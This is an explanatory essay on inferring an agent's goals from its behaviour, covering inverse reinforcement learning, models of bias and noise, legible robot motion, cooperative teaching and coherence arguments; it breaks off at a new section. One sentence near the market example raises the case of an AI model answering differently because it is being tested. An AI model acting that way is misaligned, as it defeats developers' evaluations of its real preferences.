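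More data can't resolve this ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no method can use behaviour alone to separate two reward functions that produce identical behaviour. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since nobody needs to know whether the commuter's rewards are all twice as large, but some of it hides things an observer would want to know.

### Learning from mistakes

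An observer needs an assumption about how the agent turns rewards into actions. The simplest is that it always takes the best action available. A more common one is the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are more likely but not certain:

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × Q).

Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a given action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. β measures how reliably it picks actions with a higher Q. An agent with a β of 0 chooses at random, and as β rises it picks the action with the highest Q more often.

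Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between an apple and nothing, which is worth 0 to it. An observer knows that the apple is worth either 1 or 3 to the agent and thinks the two values are equally likely. If the agent always chooses the option it values more, it takes the apple every time in both cases, so the observer never learns which value is correct.

If β is 1, the agent takes an apple worth 1 with probability e/(e + 1), or 73 per cent, and an apple worth 3 with probability e³/(e³ + 1), or 95 per cent. Suppose it takes seven apples in ten choices. Each apple it takes is 1.3 times as likely if apples are worth 3, but each refusal is 5.7 times as likely if they are worth 1. Together, the ten choices are about 29 times as likely if apples are worth 1, so the observer's confidence that they are worth 1 rises from 50 per cent to about 97 per cent. The evidence for the lower value comes from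 the three refusals, which were all mistakes, since even an apple worth 1 is better than nothing.

Too many mistakes would be as uninformative as too few.

| β | Takes an apple worth 1 | Takes an apple worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 57% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.99997% |
| Perfect chooser | 100% | 100% |

The observer also has to know β to work out the size of the rewards. An apple worth 3 to an agent with a β of 1 leads to the same choices as an apple worth 1 to an agent with a β of 3. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, notes that an observer can't separate the size of rewards from the amount of noise without fixing one of them. Often this doesn't matter, because getting β wrong multiplies every inferred reward by the same number. The observer would still learn that the price-list agent values a loaf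 at two apples.

Economists use the same formula but interpret it differently, as Rawat and Rust explain. In their models the agent always takes its best option, but for reasons the observer can only partly see. For example, it may have refused an apple because it had just eaten. An agent can therefore look incoherent only because the observer is missing information.

### Eight ways to be irrational

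People's mistakes are not purely random. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied how different kinds of mistake affect what an observer can learn. They started from the Bellman equation, which describes a perfect decision-maker:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r + γV(s′)].

V(s) is the value of being in situation s. For each action, the agent adds the immediate reward, r, to the value of the next situation, s′, and averages over the possible outcomes using their probabilities, P. V(s) is the highest of these averages. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count.

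For example, a student can relax this evening, which is worth 3, or revise, which is worth nothing tonight but gives her a 60 per cent chance of passing an exam tomorrow. Passing is worth 10. If γ is 0.9, revising is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.4, so she revises. If γ is 0.4, revising is worth only 2.4, so she relaxes. With a γ of 0.9, she would also relax if she wrongly believed her chance of passing was 30 per cent, because revising would then seem worth only 2.7. Chan and colleagues created eight biases by altering parts of the equation in this way.

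| Part of the equation | Bias | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the maximum | Boltzmann noise | Better actions are only more likely |
| Probabilities | Illusion of control | Likely outcomes seem more certain than they are |
| Probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Good or bad outcomes seem too likely |
| Rewards | Prospect bias | Large gains and losses count for less than their full size, and losses may count more than gains |
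| Adding present and future | Extremal bias | The best moment matters more than the total |
| Discounting | Low discount factor | Later rewards count for too little |
| Discounting | Short horizon | Rewards beyond a fixed number of steps don't count |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Value falls steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones |

The study used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check the observer's answers. It generated 20 random environments, each with ten situations and two possible actions. Three situations had unknown rewards, each with four possible values, which made 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 candidate reward functions. The observer watched the simulated person for up to 30 steps and then calculated how probable each candidate was, using a correct model of the person's bias. The observer scored well if it gave the true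 candidate a high probability.

After 30 steps, all of the eight biases except prospect bias could make simulated people easier to read than perfect rationality did. Optimism was the most informative, followed by the illusion of control and Boltzmann noise. The illusion of control was most informative in reverse, when the simulated people thought the world was more random than it was.

This comparison is favorable to the biases because it uses each one at its most informative strength. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made people harder to read. The experiment shows that most biases can help an observer at the right strength, but not that biased people are usually easier to understand.

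As with the apples, this is because rational people may all act the same way despite having different values, whereas biased people's actions may vary with their values. In another simulation, people crossed a frozen lake with holes in it to reach one of two rewards. Rational people always took a detour to the larger reward, whether the nearer one was worth 0 or 1. Short-sighted people went to the nearer one only if it was worth 1, so their choice revealed its value.

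Chan and colleagues found a similar effect with simulated drivers changing lanes. Each driver had one of four levels of concern for speed, so an observer with no evidence would give the true level a probability of 25 per cent. After watching a driver who planned three steps ahead, the observer typically gave it about 50 per cent. With a driver who planned seven steps ahead, the figure stayed at about 25 per cent, because these drivers all merged between the same two cars, whatever their concern for speed. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed were easier to read because they drove worse, going off the road to overtake.

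The researchers also proved that in cases like the apple example, noisy choices can eventually identify the exact reward among any number of candidates, while perfect choices reveal nothing. But this may take many choices, because with a β of 1, an agent refuses an apple worth 10 about once in 22,000 choices and an apple worth 11 about once in 60,000.

All these advantages depend on a correct model of the bias. When the observer treated every bias as Boltzmann noise, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour altogether. Ignoring the behaviour would leave the true candidate, one of 64, with a probability of 1.6 per cent, but misreading it can make the observer almost certain of a wrong one. On the frozen lake, the observer would take a short-sighted person's choice of the nearer reward as a sign that the farther one was not much better.

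Even a rough model of the bias often worked better than the Boltzmann model, though. The observer could know the type of bias but not its strength, or even mistake one kind of short-sightedness for another, and still do better.

### Changing one's mind

Hyperbolic discounting is especially relevant to coherence because it can make people reverse their own decisions. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and enjoying the results one step later has a reward of 30. The agent divides rewards one step away by 2 and rewards two steps away by 3.

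At the start, joining the gym and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home, worth 0. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it would rather go home. Agents with this same reward function behave differently depending on how they handle the conflict. A naive agent joins and never exercises, a sophisticated agent foresees the conflict and doesn't join, and a resolute agent joins and exercises as planned.

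An observer who assumed that these agents were consistent might decide that the naive one likes owning a membership and the sophisticated one doesn't care about fitness. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman tried to avoid such errors by inferring preferences and biases together. They specified some possible biases, including hyperbolic discounting and short-sighted planning, and used probability theory to find which combination of biases and preferences best explained the behaviour. As Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, this work showed that assuming mistakes are random noise can fail, because people who keep making the same mistake look as if they want its results.

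Even with a correct model of someone's inconsistency, we may be unable to infer from her behaviour what she would do without it. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly all environments of the kind they study, reward functions that lead to identical behaviour in a hyperbolic discounter can lead to different behaviour in a consistent agent, so even unlimited data on the discounter would not settle what the consistent agent would do. The same problem arises between two consistent agents with different discount factors, so inconsistency is not its only cause. But people who want to help the naive gym member have a particular reason to ask what she would do if she were consistent.

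This seems to conflict with the finding that hyperbolic discounting can make people easier to read, but Chan and colleagues gave their observer 64 candidates, while Skalse and Abate allow any reward function. An observer who already knows a lot about what people might want can learn much more from their mistakes.

### Telling values from biases

Evans and colleagues chose in advance which biases to consider. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer could learn without doing so. In their model, the observer sees only a person's actions. A planner, which includes all her biases, produces those actions from a reward function, which represents what she wants.

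A woman who joins a gym and never goes may want to be fit but have little willpower. She could also be perfectly rational and want an unused membership, or she could want the opposite of everything she does and be so irrational that she always takes the worst option. She might even want nothing and have a planner, the process that turns goals into actions, that would produce the same behaviour whatever she wanted. Any reward function fits her behaviour if the observer can choose the planner freely, and watching her in other situations doesn't necessarily help.

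Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. Every explanation must generate the woman's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The explanation that she wants to do exactly what she does needs little beyond that description, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be.

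The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify the strength of each bias. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect how much people will pay for things, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, and they give arguments for this but no proof.

Their other objection to simplicity doesn't depend on the conjecture. The sensible explanation can be changed so that the woman wants the opposite of everything it says she wants, but always acts against her wants. The two reversals cancel out, so the new explanation predicts the same behaviour, and its program is barely longer. An observer therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether she likes being fit or hates it.

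These results apply to coherent agents too. A man who always takes the apple may like apples, or he may hate them and always do what he hates. Coherence helps only partly. The sensible explanation of his behaviour has no biases to describe, so simplicity no longer counts against it, but the opposite explanation is equally simple.

People often agree when they judge each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as roughly rational, which they couldn't have learned from observation alone. These assumptions can be simple. An observer who assumes that hardly anyone systematically acts against their own interests can immediately reject the reversed explanation. Chan and colleagues gave their observer something much stronger, a correct model of each person's planner.

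### When the observer's model is slightly wrong

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that when actions can vary continuously, an observer may infer a badly wrong reward function from a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts. But their proof uses a hypothetical person who departs from the model at precisely the actions the observer happens to see, which is unlikely in practice.

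They also prove, more reassuringly, that if behaviour responds to rewards smoothly enough, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. The condition roughly means that a person who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla when the chocolate gets better. Many natural biases seem to meet it, although the researchers found a simple navigation problem that doesn't.

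They tested this with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game where the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer had to infer the pad's location. Its estimates improved steadily as the researchers replaced its model of near-perfect play with one based on how these people actually played. This is encouraging, but the observer had to infer only one number, and the theory assumes that the data support a single best answer.

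Skalse and Abate are less optimistic. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that even a tiny error about an agent's discount factor, or about the effects of its actions, can make an observer infer a reward function that has almost nothing to do with the true one.

Suppose a man values money tomorrow at 90 per cent of its value today. Someone offers him $1,000 tomorrow if he pays $900 and sits through an opera today. For him the payments cancel out, and he would pay $5 to avoid the opera, so the deal is worth −$5. An observer correctly infers this total from how often he rejects such deals, but thinks he values tomorrow's money at 89 per cent. On that assumption the payments lose him $10, so the observer concludes that he likes opera and values it at $5. With larger payments, a smaller error would have the same effect.

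The man in this example is perfectly coherent, so the danger isn't limited to people with biases. But the example is a worst case, where large payments almost cancel out and hide a small preference. An observer who already knew the man disliked opera would notice something was wrong. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, provided the true one isn't among them.

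They also object to how Hong and colleagues measure errors, because a small numerical error does not quite guarantee that the observer understands what a person wants. If an apple is worth 0.01 to her, an observer who thinks it is worth −0.01 is off by only 0.02 but will expect her to refuse every apple. An observer who thinks it is worth 100 is much further off but will correctly expect her to prefer an apple to nothing.

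Some errors do little harm. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate show that an observer using the Boltzmann model can be completely wrong about β and still correctly rank all the ways the agent could behave. The observer can also identify the best actions for any agent that takes them more often than the alternatives, even if its mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann formula. The naive gym member doesn't meet this condition because she regularly makes a choice that defeats her own plan. An observer who assumes perfect rationality has no such guarantee if the assumption is even slightly wrong.

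An observer with the wrong model may get no warning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the calculation still produces a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the agent's own.

### When the observer can choose the questions

A perfect chooser revealed nothing about the value of apples because the observer saw only one kind of choice. Suppose an apple is worth either 1 or 3, and the observer can offer a choice between an apple and a loaf of bread worth 2. The perfect chooser takes the apple if it is worth 3 and the bread if the apple is worth 1, so a single choice reveals the apple's value. An agent with a β of 1 makes the right choice only 73 per cent of the time. Its mistakes, which helped the observer before, now only slow the observer down, who would need about eight choices on average to become 98 per cent sure.

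Incoherence is more useful to an observer who can't vary the options. At the market in the first section, the price-list agent spent everything on bread. Suppose instead that it follows the Boltzmann model with a β of 2 and chooses what to spend each coin on by value per coin. It will spend about 46 per cent on bread, 21 per cent on books, 17 per cent on candles, 10 per cent on blankets and 6 per cent on apples. An observer who knows β and the value of one good can then work out all five values without waiting for prices to change. However, the agent gets about 15 per cent less value from its money than it would by buying only bread.

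Incoherence is sometimes worth its drawbacks. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act irrationally, for instance by being short-sighted, when they demonstrate a task to a robot, so that the robot learns more about what they want. An observer could use this incoherence because its cause would be known.

Everyday human inconsistency is harder to use, because observers seldom know which biases are at work or how strong they are, and can't put people through thousands of test choices. Developers can test an AI model this way, as Plunkett and colleagues did with products such as condos and refrigerators. An observer who can run such tests will usually find a coherent agent easier to read, provided the agent really is coherent and doesn't answer differently because it is being tested.

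## How much harder is it to read many goals than one?

A perfectly coherent agent can still be hard to read if it cares about many things. One way to measure the difficulty is to count the goals it might have. If an agent values exactly one of ten goods, there are ten possible goals. If each good can be worth 0, 1, 2 or 3 coins to it, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million.

Information theory measures this uncertainty in bits, each of which halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Finding the right goal among ten takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and finding it among 4¹⁰, or about a million, takes 20. An observer who cares only about relative values can merge goals that differ only in scale, such as two goals in which only apples have value, 1 coin in one and 3 in the other. But this removes only about 2,000 of the million goals, so finding the right one still takes almost exactly 20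 bits.

A choice between two options yields at most one bit, so an observer needs three or four choices to read the single-minded agent and at least 20 to read the broad one. The observer has to design the choices well to reach these minimums. For the single-minded agent, the observer can divide the goods between two bags, see which bag the agent takes, and keep dividing the chosen bag the same way. For the broad agent, the observer can offer each good for 1.5 coins, then for 2.5 coins if the agent accepts or 0.5 if it refuses.

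| Number of goods | Agent values one of them | Agent values each at one of four levels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 bits | 20 bits |
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 200 bits |
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 2,000 bits |

Doubling the number of goods adds one bit for the single-minded agent but doubles the total for the broad one.

### What the count assumes

The comparison assumes that the observer already knows which agent is single-minded. An observer who thinks all million goals are possible must also rule out goals that involve more than one good. The observer can do this quickly by finding one good that the agent values, then offering the other nine together for half a coin. If the agent refuses, all nine are worthless to it. So the observer can identify a single-minded agent in at most five choices, even without knowing beforehand that it is single-minded.

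The count also assumes that the agent never makes mistakes. An agent that makes the right choice only 73 per cent of the time, like the one with a β of 1 in the last section, reveals at most 0.16 bits per choice. The observer would then need at least 21 choices for the single-minded agent and 125 for the broad one, which is still about six times as many.

The observer can learn either agent's goal from fewer choices by offering more options at once. If the single-minded agent can pick any one of the ten goods, a single choice reveals its goal. For the broad agent, the observer would need to see at least seven choices among ten options. The count understates how hard broad goals are to read, though, because it leaves out any effect that one good has on the value of another. Ten goods form 45 pairs, and if each pair could affect the agent in one of four ways, its goal would take another 90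 bits to describe.

Values often have structure that makes them easier to infer. If an agent values ten foods only for their taste and nourishment, an observer who knows how tasty and nourishing each food is has to infer only two weights, which takes 4 bits. That agent's goal is narrower than it seems. But structure can also help when goals really are broad. Parents who want their children to be healthy usually want them to be educated too, so evidence of one desire is evidence of the other. And if everyone in a town had one of eight sets of values, 3 bits would identify a person's set, however many values it contained.

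Observers would have to learn the eight sets first, but they could combine evidence from the whole town. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a similar idea. One part of its model learns features that matter to all the goals, and smaller parts learn how those features determine the reward for each goal.

Twenty bits is also very little to communicate, since a computer normally uses more to store a three-letter word. An honest agent that knew its own values could state them in a sentence. Breadth is therefore mainly a problem for observers who must rely on behaviour, either because they don't trust the agent or because it can't describe its goal accurately, like the model Plunkett and colleagues trained.

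### Goals that take turns

Some agents pursue different goals at different times. A driver may want a safe trip to the shops one day and a fast trip to a meeting the next. An observer who assumes both trips had the same goal may infer a compromise between safety and speed that fits neither trip.

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, developed a way to sort such trips when nobody has labelled them. Their program starts with several random guesses about the driver's goals. It uses the Boltzmann model to calculate how likely each trip is to have come from each goal. Then it adjusts each goal to fit the trips, giving more weight to those that probably belong to it, and repeats these two steps.

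In one test, the program had to sort twelve paths across a small grid by goal. Five paths avoided puddles and seven ignored them. The researchers allowed for five goals, but the program found only two distinct ones and made the other three copies of these. When a path could have come from either goal, the program assigned the path partly to each.

The researchers also asked a person to imitate four kinds of driver in a simulator, including a safe one and one who hit every car. The program was better at working out what a new driver wanted when it sorted the earlier drives by goal than when it pooled them all or ignored them. Pooling probably did badly because averaging a driver who avoids crashes with one who seeks them produces a driver who is indifferent to crashes.

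This method requires the observer to guess the maximum number of goals. In 2012, *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* removed that requirement by letting the program create a new goal when the existing ones explain a path badly. Choi and Kim tested the program on twelve games of Mario Bros by four players with different styles. It grouped one of the coin collector's games with the expert's, and split the enemy killer's games between two groups. Even so, the rewards it inferred matched the players' styles. For the coin collector, the inferred reward was 1 for collecting a coin and −0.81 for killing an enemy.

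In a simpler test, sorting helped when there were enough paths per agent, but with few paths it worked no better than inferring a separate goal from each one. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) also notes that most methods of this kind can handle only situations that fall into distinct categories, not large, continuously varying ones.

Both programs assume that an agent's goal stays the same throughout a path, which makes several goals much easier to read. An agent that wants only apples on some days, only books on others and only candles on the rest is as easy to read on any given day as an agent with a single goal. A bakery owner who concentrates on profit one year and on her staff the next is easier to read than one who weighs both in every decision. But someone who watches only briefly may see one goal and assume there are no others.

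### Goals in order of priority

An agent can also rank its goals, like the delivery robot that considers parcels only when its options are equally safe. Exact ties are rare, so *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) treats small differences as ties. Its method uses an agent's choices between pairs of options to infer what the agent values, in what order, and how large a difference must be to matter.

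The first test of the method used simulated cancer treatment. The simulated doctors' first priority was to keep a patient's white blood cell count at a safe level, and their second was to shrink the tumour. The method predicted 92.4 per cent of new choices correctly, compared with 89.1 per cent for a method that inferred a single reward function from the same choices. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the test had only five repetitions and a margin of error of 2.7 points.

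They then analysed how the United States allocated livers for transplant in 2019, using about 2.4 million comparisons between patients. They based each patient's need on how long the patient would survive without a transplant, and benefit on how many days a transplant would add. A single reward function gave a day of need about 1.6 times the weight of a day of benefit, which implies that a big enough benefit could outweigh any difference in need. The ranked version suggested that no benefit could outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days.

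The ranked version is closer to how the system works. American hospitals receive liver offers for their sickest patients first, and doctors can then decline an offer and wait for a better match. An observer who assumed a fixed trade-off between need and benefit would have missed this ranking.

Identifying a complete ranking of ten goods takes 21.8 bits, slightly more than identifying the ten weights. But as Hüyük and colleagues point out, lower priorities rarely affect a decision, because they matter only when all the higher ones tie. Identifying the top two goods in order takes only 6.5 bits and may be enough to predict nearly everything the agent does. An agent that cares about ten things can therefore be almost as predictable as one that cares about two. However, observers may never discover the other eight, and could be surprised by what the agent does in an unusual choice where the top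 two tie.

### Acting so that others can tell

The agents so far have done nothing to help the observer, but people often help, for instance by writing more neatly in a note to a colleague than in a diary. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) uses handwriting to explain the difference between legible and predictable movement. A robot's movement is legible if an observer can quickly work out the robot's goal from it, and predictable if it is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

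Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, showed that legibility and predictability can conflict. If two cups stand close together, people expect a robot to reach straight for its target, but at first they can't tell from that motion which cup it is reaching for. The robot can make its goal clearer by curving its arm away from the other cup.

In their model, the observer judges each possible goal by how much of a detour the movement would be if that were the goal:

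probability of a goal ∝ prior probability × exp(−detour).

The detour is the cost of the movement so far plus the lowest cost of finishing from there, minus the lowest cost of the whole movement from the start.

Suppose each cup is 10 units away and the robot wants the one on the right. After it has moved 5 units straight towards that cup, it is 5 units from the right cup and 6 from the left. The detour is 0 for the right cup and 1 for the left, so an observer who began by thinking the cups equally likely would be 73 per cent confident that the robot wanted the right one. If the robot curves outwards instead, it might travel 5.5 units and be 5 from the right cup and 7 from the left. The detours are then 0.5 and 2.5, and the observer's confidence rises to 88 per cent, but the robot's whole trip is 5 per cent longer.

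Exaggerating a robot's movement makes its goal more legible to real observers only up to a point, although under the formula legibility can sometimes keep increasing without limit. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa showed about 300 people videos of a moving point and asked them to stop the video once they knew which of two goals it was heading for. Curved paths were more legible than the direct one, but beyond a certain point more exaggeration didn't help. In a follow-up with 90 people, viewers were less confident halfway through the most exaggerated path than halfway through a moderately curved one, and more inclined to think the point was heading for neither goal.

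Moderate exaggeration can be useful in practice. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) tested predictable and legible movement in a physical task that people and a robot shared. The results suggested that such movement improved the team's performance and increased people's trust and comfort.

The same idea applies to plans made up of separate actions. Chakraborti and colleagues describe plans consistent with at most *j* of the goals an observer considers possible. If there are ten possible goals and *j* is 1, the plan reveals the agent's goal. If *j* is 2, the plan provides 2.3 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify it. Keeping *j* small is harder with broad goals, because a plan that ruled out 99.9 per cent of the million possible sets of weights would still leave about a thousand.

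### What it costs to be clear

Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, measured how much efficiency an agent gives up to be more legible. They used existing planning software to produce up to 200 plans for reaching a goal, then chose the plan that would best help a simulated observer tell that goal from three others. Across nine kinds of problem, the chosen plans were on average 54 per cent more legible than the most efficient ones but about twice as long. When they penalised long plans, the gain in legibility fell to 16 per cent and the added length to 36 per cent.

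The trade-off between legibility and plan length depended heavily on the problem. When the observer saw every action, the most legible plans for kitchen tasks were 43 per cent more legible and 26 per cent longer. For stacking blocks, they were about 2.4 times as legible but more than six times as long, because the planner could keep repeating actions that signalled its goal. For detecting intruders, no plan was more legible than the most efficient one.

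A longer route can save time if it helps a partner. In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025) simulated pairs of agents that had to collect six food items together. Only the leader knew the order, so the follower had to infer the next item from the leader's movements. The researchers trained some leaders with a legible decision process, which rewards an agent for actions that point to its own goal rather than the alternatives.

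Pairs with a legible leader finished significantly faster on five of the seven grid sizes and about equally fast on the other two. On the larger grids, the follower identified each item roughly 8 to 17 steps sooner. The follower therefore wasted less time going the wrong way, which made up for any extra distance the leader travelled.

Legibility helped less when the targets could run away. On the smallest grid, two hunters caught all seven prey in about 90 steps with a legible leader and 113 with an efficient one. On the larger grids, the two kinds of leader did equally well. The follower on the middle-sized grid still worked out a legible leader's target sooner, but the hunt was no faster. Faria and colleagues suggest that prey on larger grids have more chance to cluster while the leader is signalling.

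### Teaching by demonstration

A robot reaching for a cup has only one goal to communicate, while a person with several values may have to show how she would trade them off. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person who knows her reward function and a robot that doesn't. Both try to maximise the person's reward, which gives her a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn.

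In one example, a woman values paperclips at 0.49 each and staples at 0.51. She makes two items while a robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she thinks only about her own two items, she will make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot will conclude that she prefers staples, probably by a lot, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

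An efficient worker would make one of each only if she valued the two equally. A good teacher makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). So a person who wants others to understand her values may deliberately act against them in small ways.

The researchers also simulated demonstrations on a map where some places were more rewarding than others. A demonstrator who maximised her own reward went to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The price-list agent at the market similarly spent everything on bread. In one example, a demonstrator who was trying to teach visited both high-reward areas, and the robot learned the map much more accurately.

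Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeated the comparison with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, using either three or ten features of the map. Teaching worked better than maximising reward in both cases. Its advantage was bigger with three features by two measures of how accurately the robot inferred the demonstrator's goal. They take this as evidence that three features are easier to teach than ten, as the counting argument predicts. But they don't report a similar difference in how much reward the robot lost when it acted on what it had learned. A robot with an imperfect estimate of ten values may still do most of what a person wants.

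## Does coherence require narrow goals?

The woman who taught a robot about paperclips and staples could put a number on the value of each, and she aimed for the highest total. Many AI safety researchers expect very capable AI systems to be coherent in this way, because an agent whose choices conflict can lose things it values and get nothing in return. A coherent agent maximises a single quantity, but that quantity can depend on any number of things, so the agent can have many goals. It does need a settled way of trading them off, though researchers disagree about whether capable agents need even that.

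### Four conditions on preferences

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about which preferences between gambles can be represented by a utility function. A sure thing counts as a gamble with one possible outcome. *There are no coherence theorems* (Elliott Thornley, 2023) sets out the theorem's four conditions, or axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires |
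|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | An agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z |
| Independence | An agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a 30 per cent chance of X to a 30 per cent chance of Y, if it gets Z the rest of the time in both cases (and likewise for any other chance) |
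| Continuity | If an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and it prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z |

An agent meets all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose probability-weighted average is always higher for the gamble the agent prefers. We can work out the utilities from the agent's preferences. For the ice-cream eater in the first section, if we assign no ice cream a value of 0 and chocolate a value of 8, and the agent is indifferent between guaranteed vanilla and a 62.5 per cent chance of chocolate, then vanilla must have a value of 0.625 × 8 = 5.

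None of the axioms limits how many things an agent can value, so an agent that values several things can be as coherent as an agent that values one. An agent could score every outcome by the amount of one good, x, or by 3x + 2y + z, which counts three goods. Either way, if it ranks gambles by their average score, it can compare any two, and its preferences can't form a cycle. Adding the same chance of a third outcome to both gambles doesn't change which has the higher average.

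The axioms do exclude some agents with broad goals. The undecided agent fails completeness. The delivery robot that considers parcels only when its options are equally safe fails continuity, because it would rather stay in the depot than accept even the smallest chance of an injury to deliver a thousand parcels. Both fail because of how they combine their values, not because they have more than one.

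### Money pumps

The theorem doesn't give an agent any reason to meet the axioms. Philosophers often argue that agents should meet them by using money pumps, which are series of trades that leave an agent worse off by its own standards.

Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a dean in 1955 who has three contracts for a new recruit. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The recruit prefers the higher rank when the difference in pay is small, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But C pays a lot more than A, so she prefers C to A.

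She starts with contract A. She slips the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer the same swaps again.

Someone who cared only about pay could not have gone round this circle. But the recruit, who cares about both pay and rank, could also have avoided it without giving up either value, by always putting the same dollar value on a step in rank. If each step is worth $600 a year to her, contracts A, B and C are worth $6,200, $6,100 and $6,000, and she will keep A. If each step is worth $400, they are worth $5,800, $5,900 and $6,000, so she will pay once to switch to C and stop there.

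An agent that compares options case by case has more chances to form a circular preference when it has more options. Five options form 10 groups of three, any of which could be circular, and fifty form 19,600. An agent that gives each option a score and chooses the highest will never have a circular preference, however many options or values it has.

The dean's scheme also depends on the recruit not knowing about all three offers in advance. If she did, she would realise that swapping C for B would lead her back to A. She prefers C to A, so she would stop at C.

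Gustafsson therefore describes a version that works even on someone who knows the whole plan. The dean first asks for $20 to leave her with A. If she refuses, he will offer her B in exchange for A, and if she refuses that, he will offer her C. She works backwards from the last offer and sees that she would swap A for C. Refusing B would leave her with C, and she prefers B to C, so she would accept B. Refusing to pay would therefore leave her with B. She prefers A to B even after paying $20, so she pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

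Gustafsson finds money pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but only something close to one against agents that violate continuity. The delivery robot, which violates continuity, would pay the same fixed price to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone as to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance. This may be a poor use of money, but each payment buys a reduction in risk that the robot values, so it doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss.

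### How an agent with broad goals can act narrowly

A coherent agent can value many things and still pursue only one, as the price-list agent did when it bought only bread. Suppose an agent has 12 coins to spend on three goods, x, y and z, that cost one coin each. If its utility is 3x + 2y + z, it spends all 12 coins on x, just as an agent that valued only x would.

Now suppose its utility is 3√x + 2√y + √z, so each good adds less as the agent gets more of it. If the agent had spent everything on x, the twelfth coin would have added only about 0.44, while spending that coin on y would have added 2. The agent does best when the last bit of money it spends on each good adds the same amount. The gain from a little more of a good is proportional to the good's weight divided by the square root of the amount the agent already has. These gains are equal when the square roots of the amounts are in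 the ratio 3:2:1, so the agent divides its money 9:4:1.

| Utility | Coins on x | Coins on y | Coins on z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 3x + 2y + z | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 3√x + 2√y + √z | 7.7 | 3.4 | 0.9 |

All three agents are coherent. The last one spreads its spending because of diminishing returns, which the axioms neither require nor forbid. Diminishing returns also make it cautious. It prefers 4 units of x for certain, worth 3 × √4 = 6, to an even chance of 9 units or nothing, worth ½ × 3 × √9 = 4.5, even though the gamble gives more x on average.

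So coherence doesn't show that an agent will behave single-mindedly. Varied behaviour also doesn't show that an agent has many values, since an investor who wants only money may buy shares in fifty companies.

### Does coherence predict anything?

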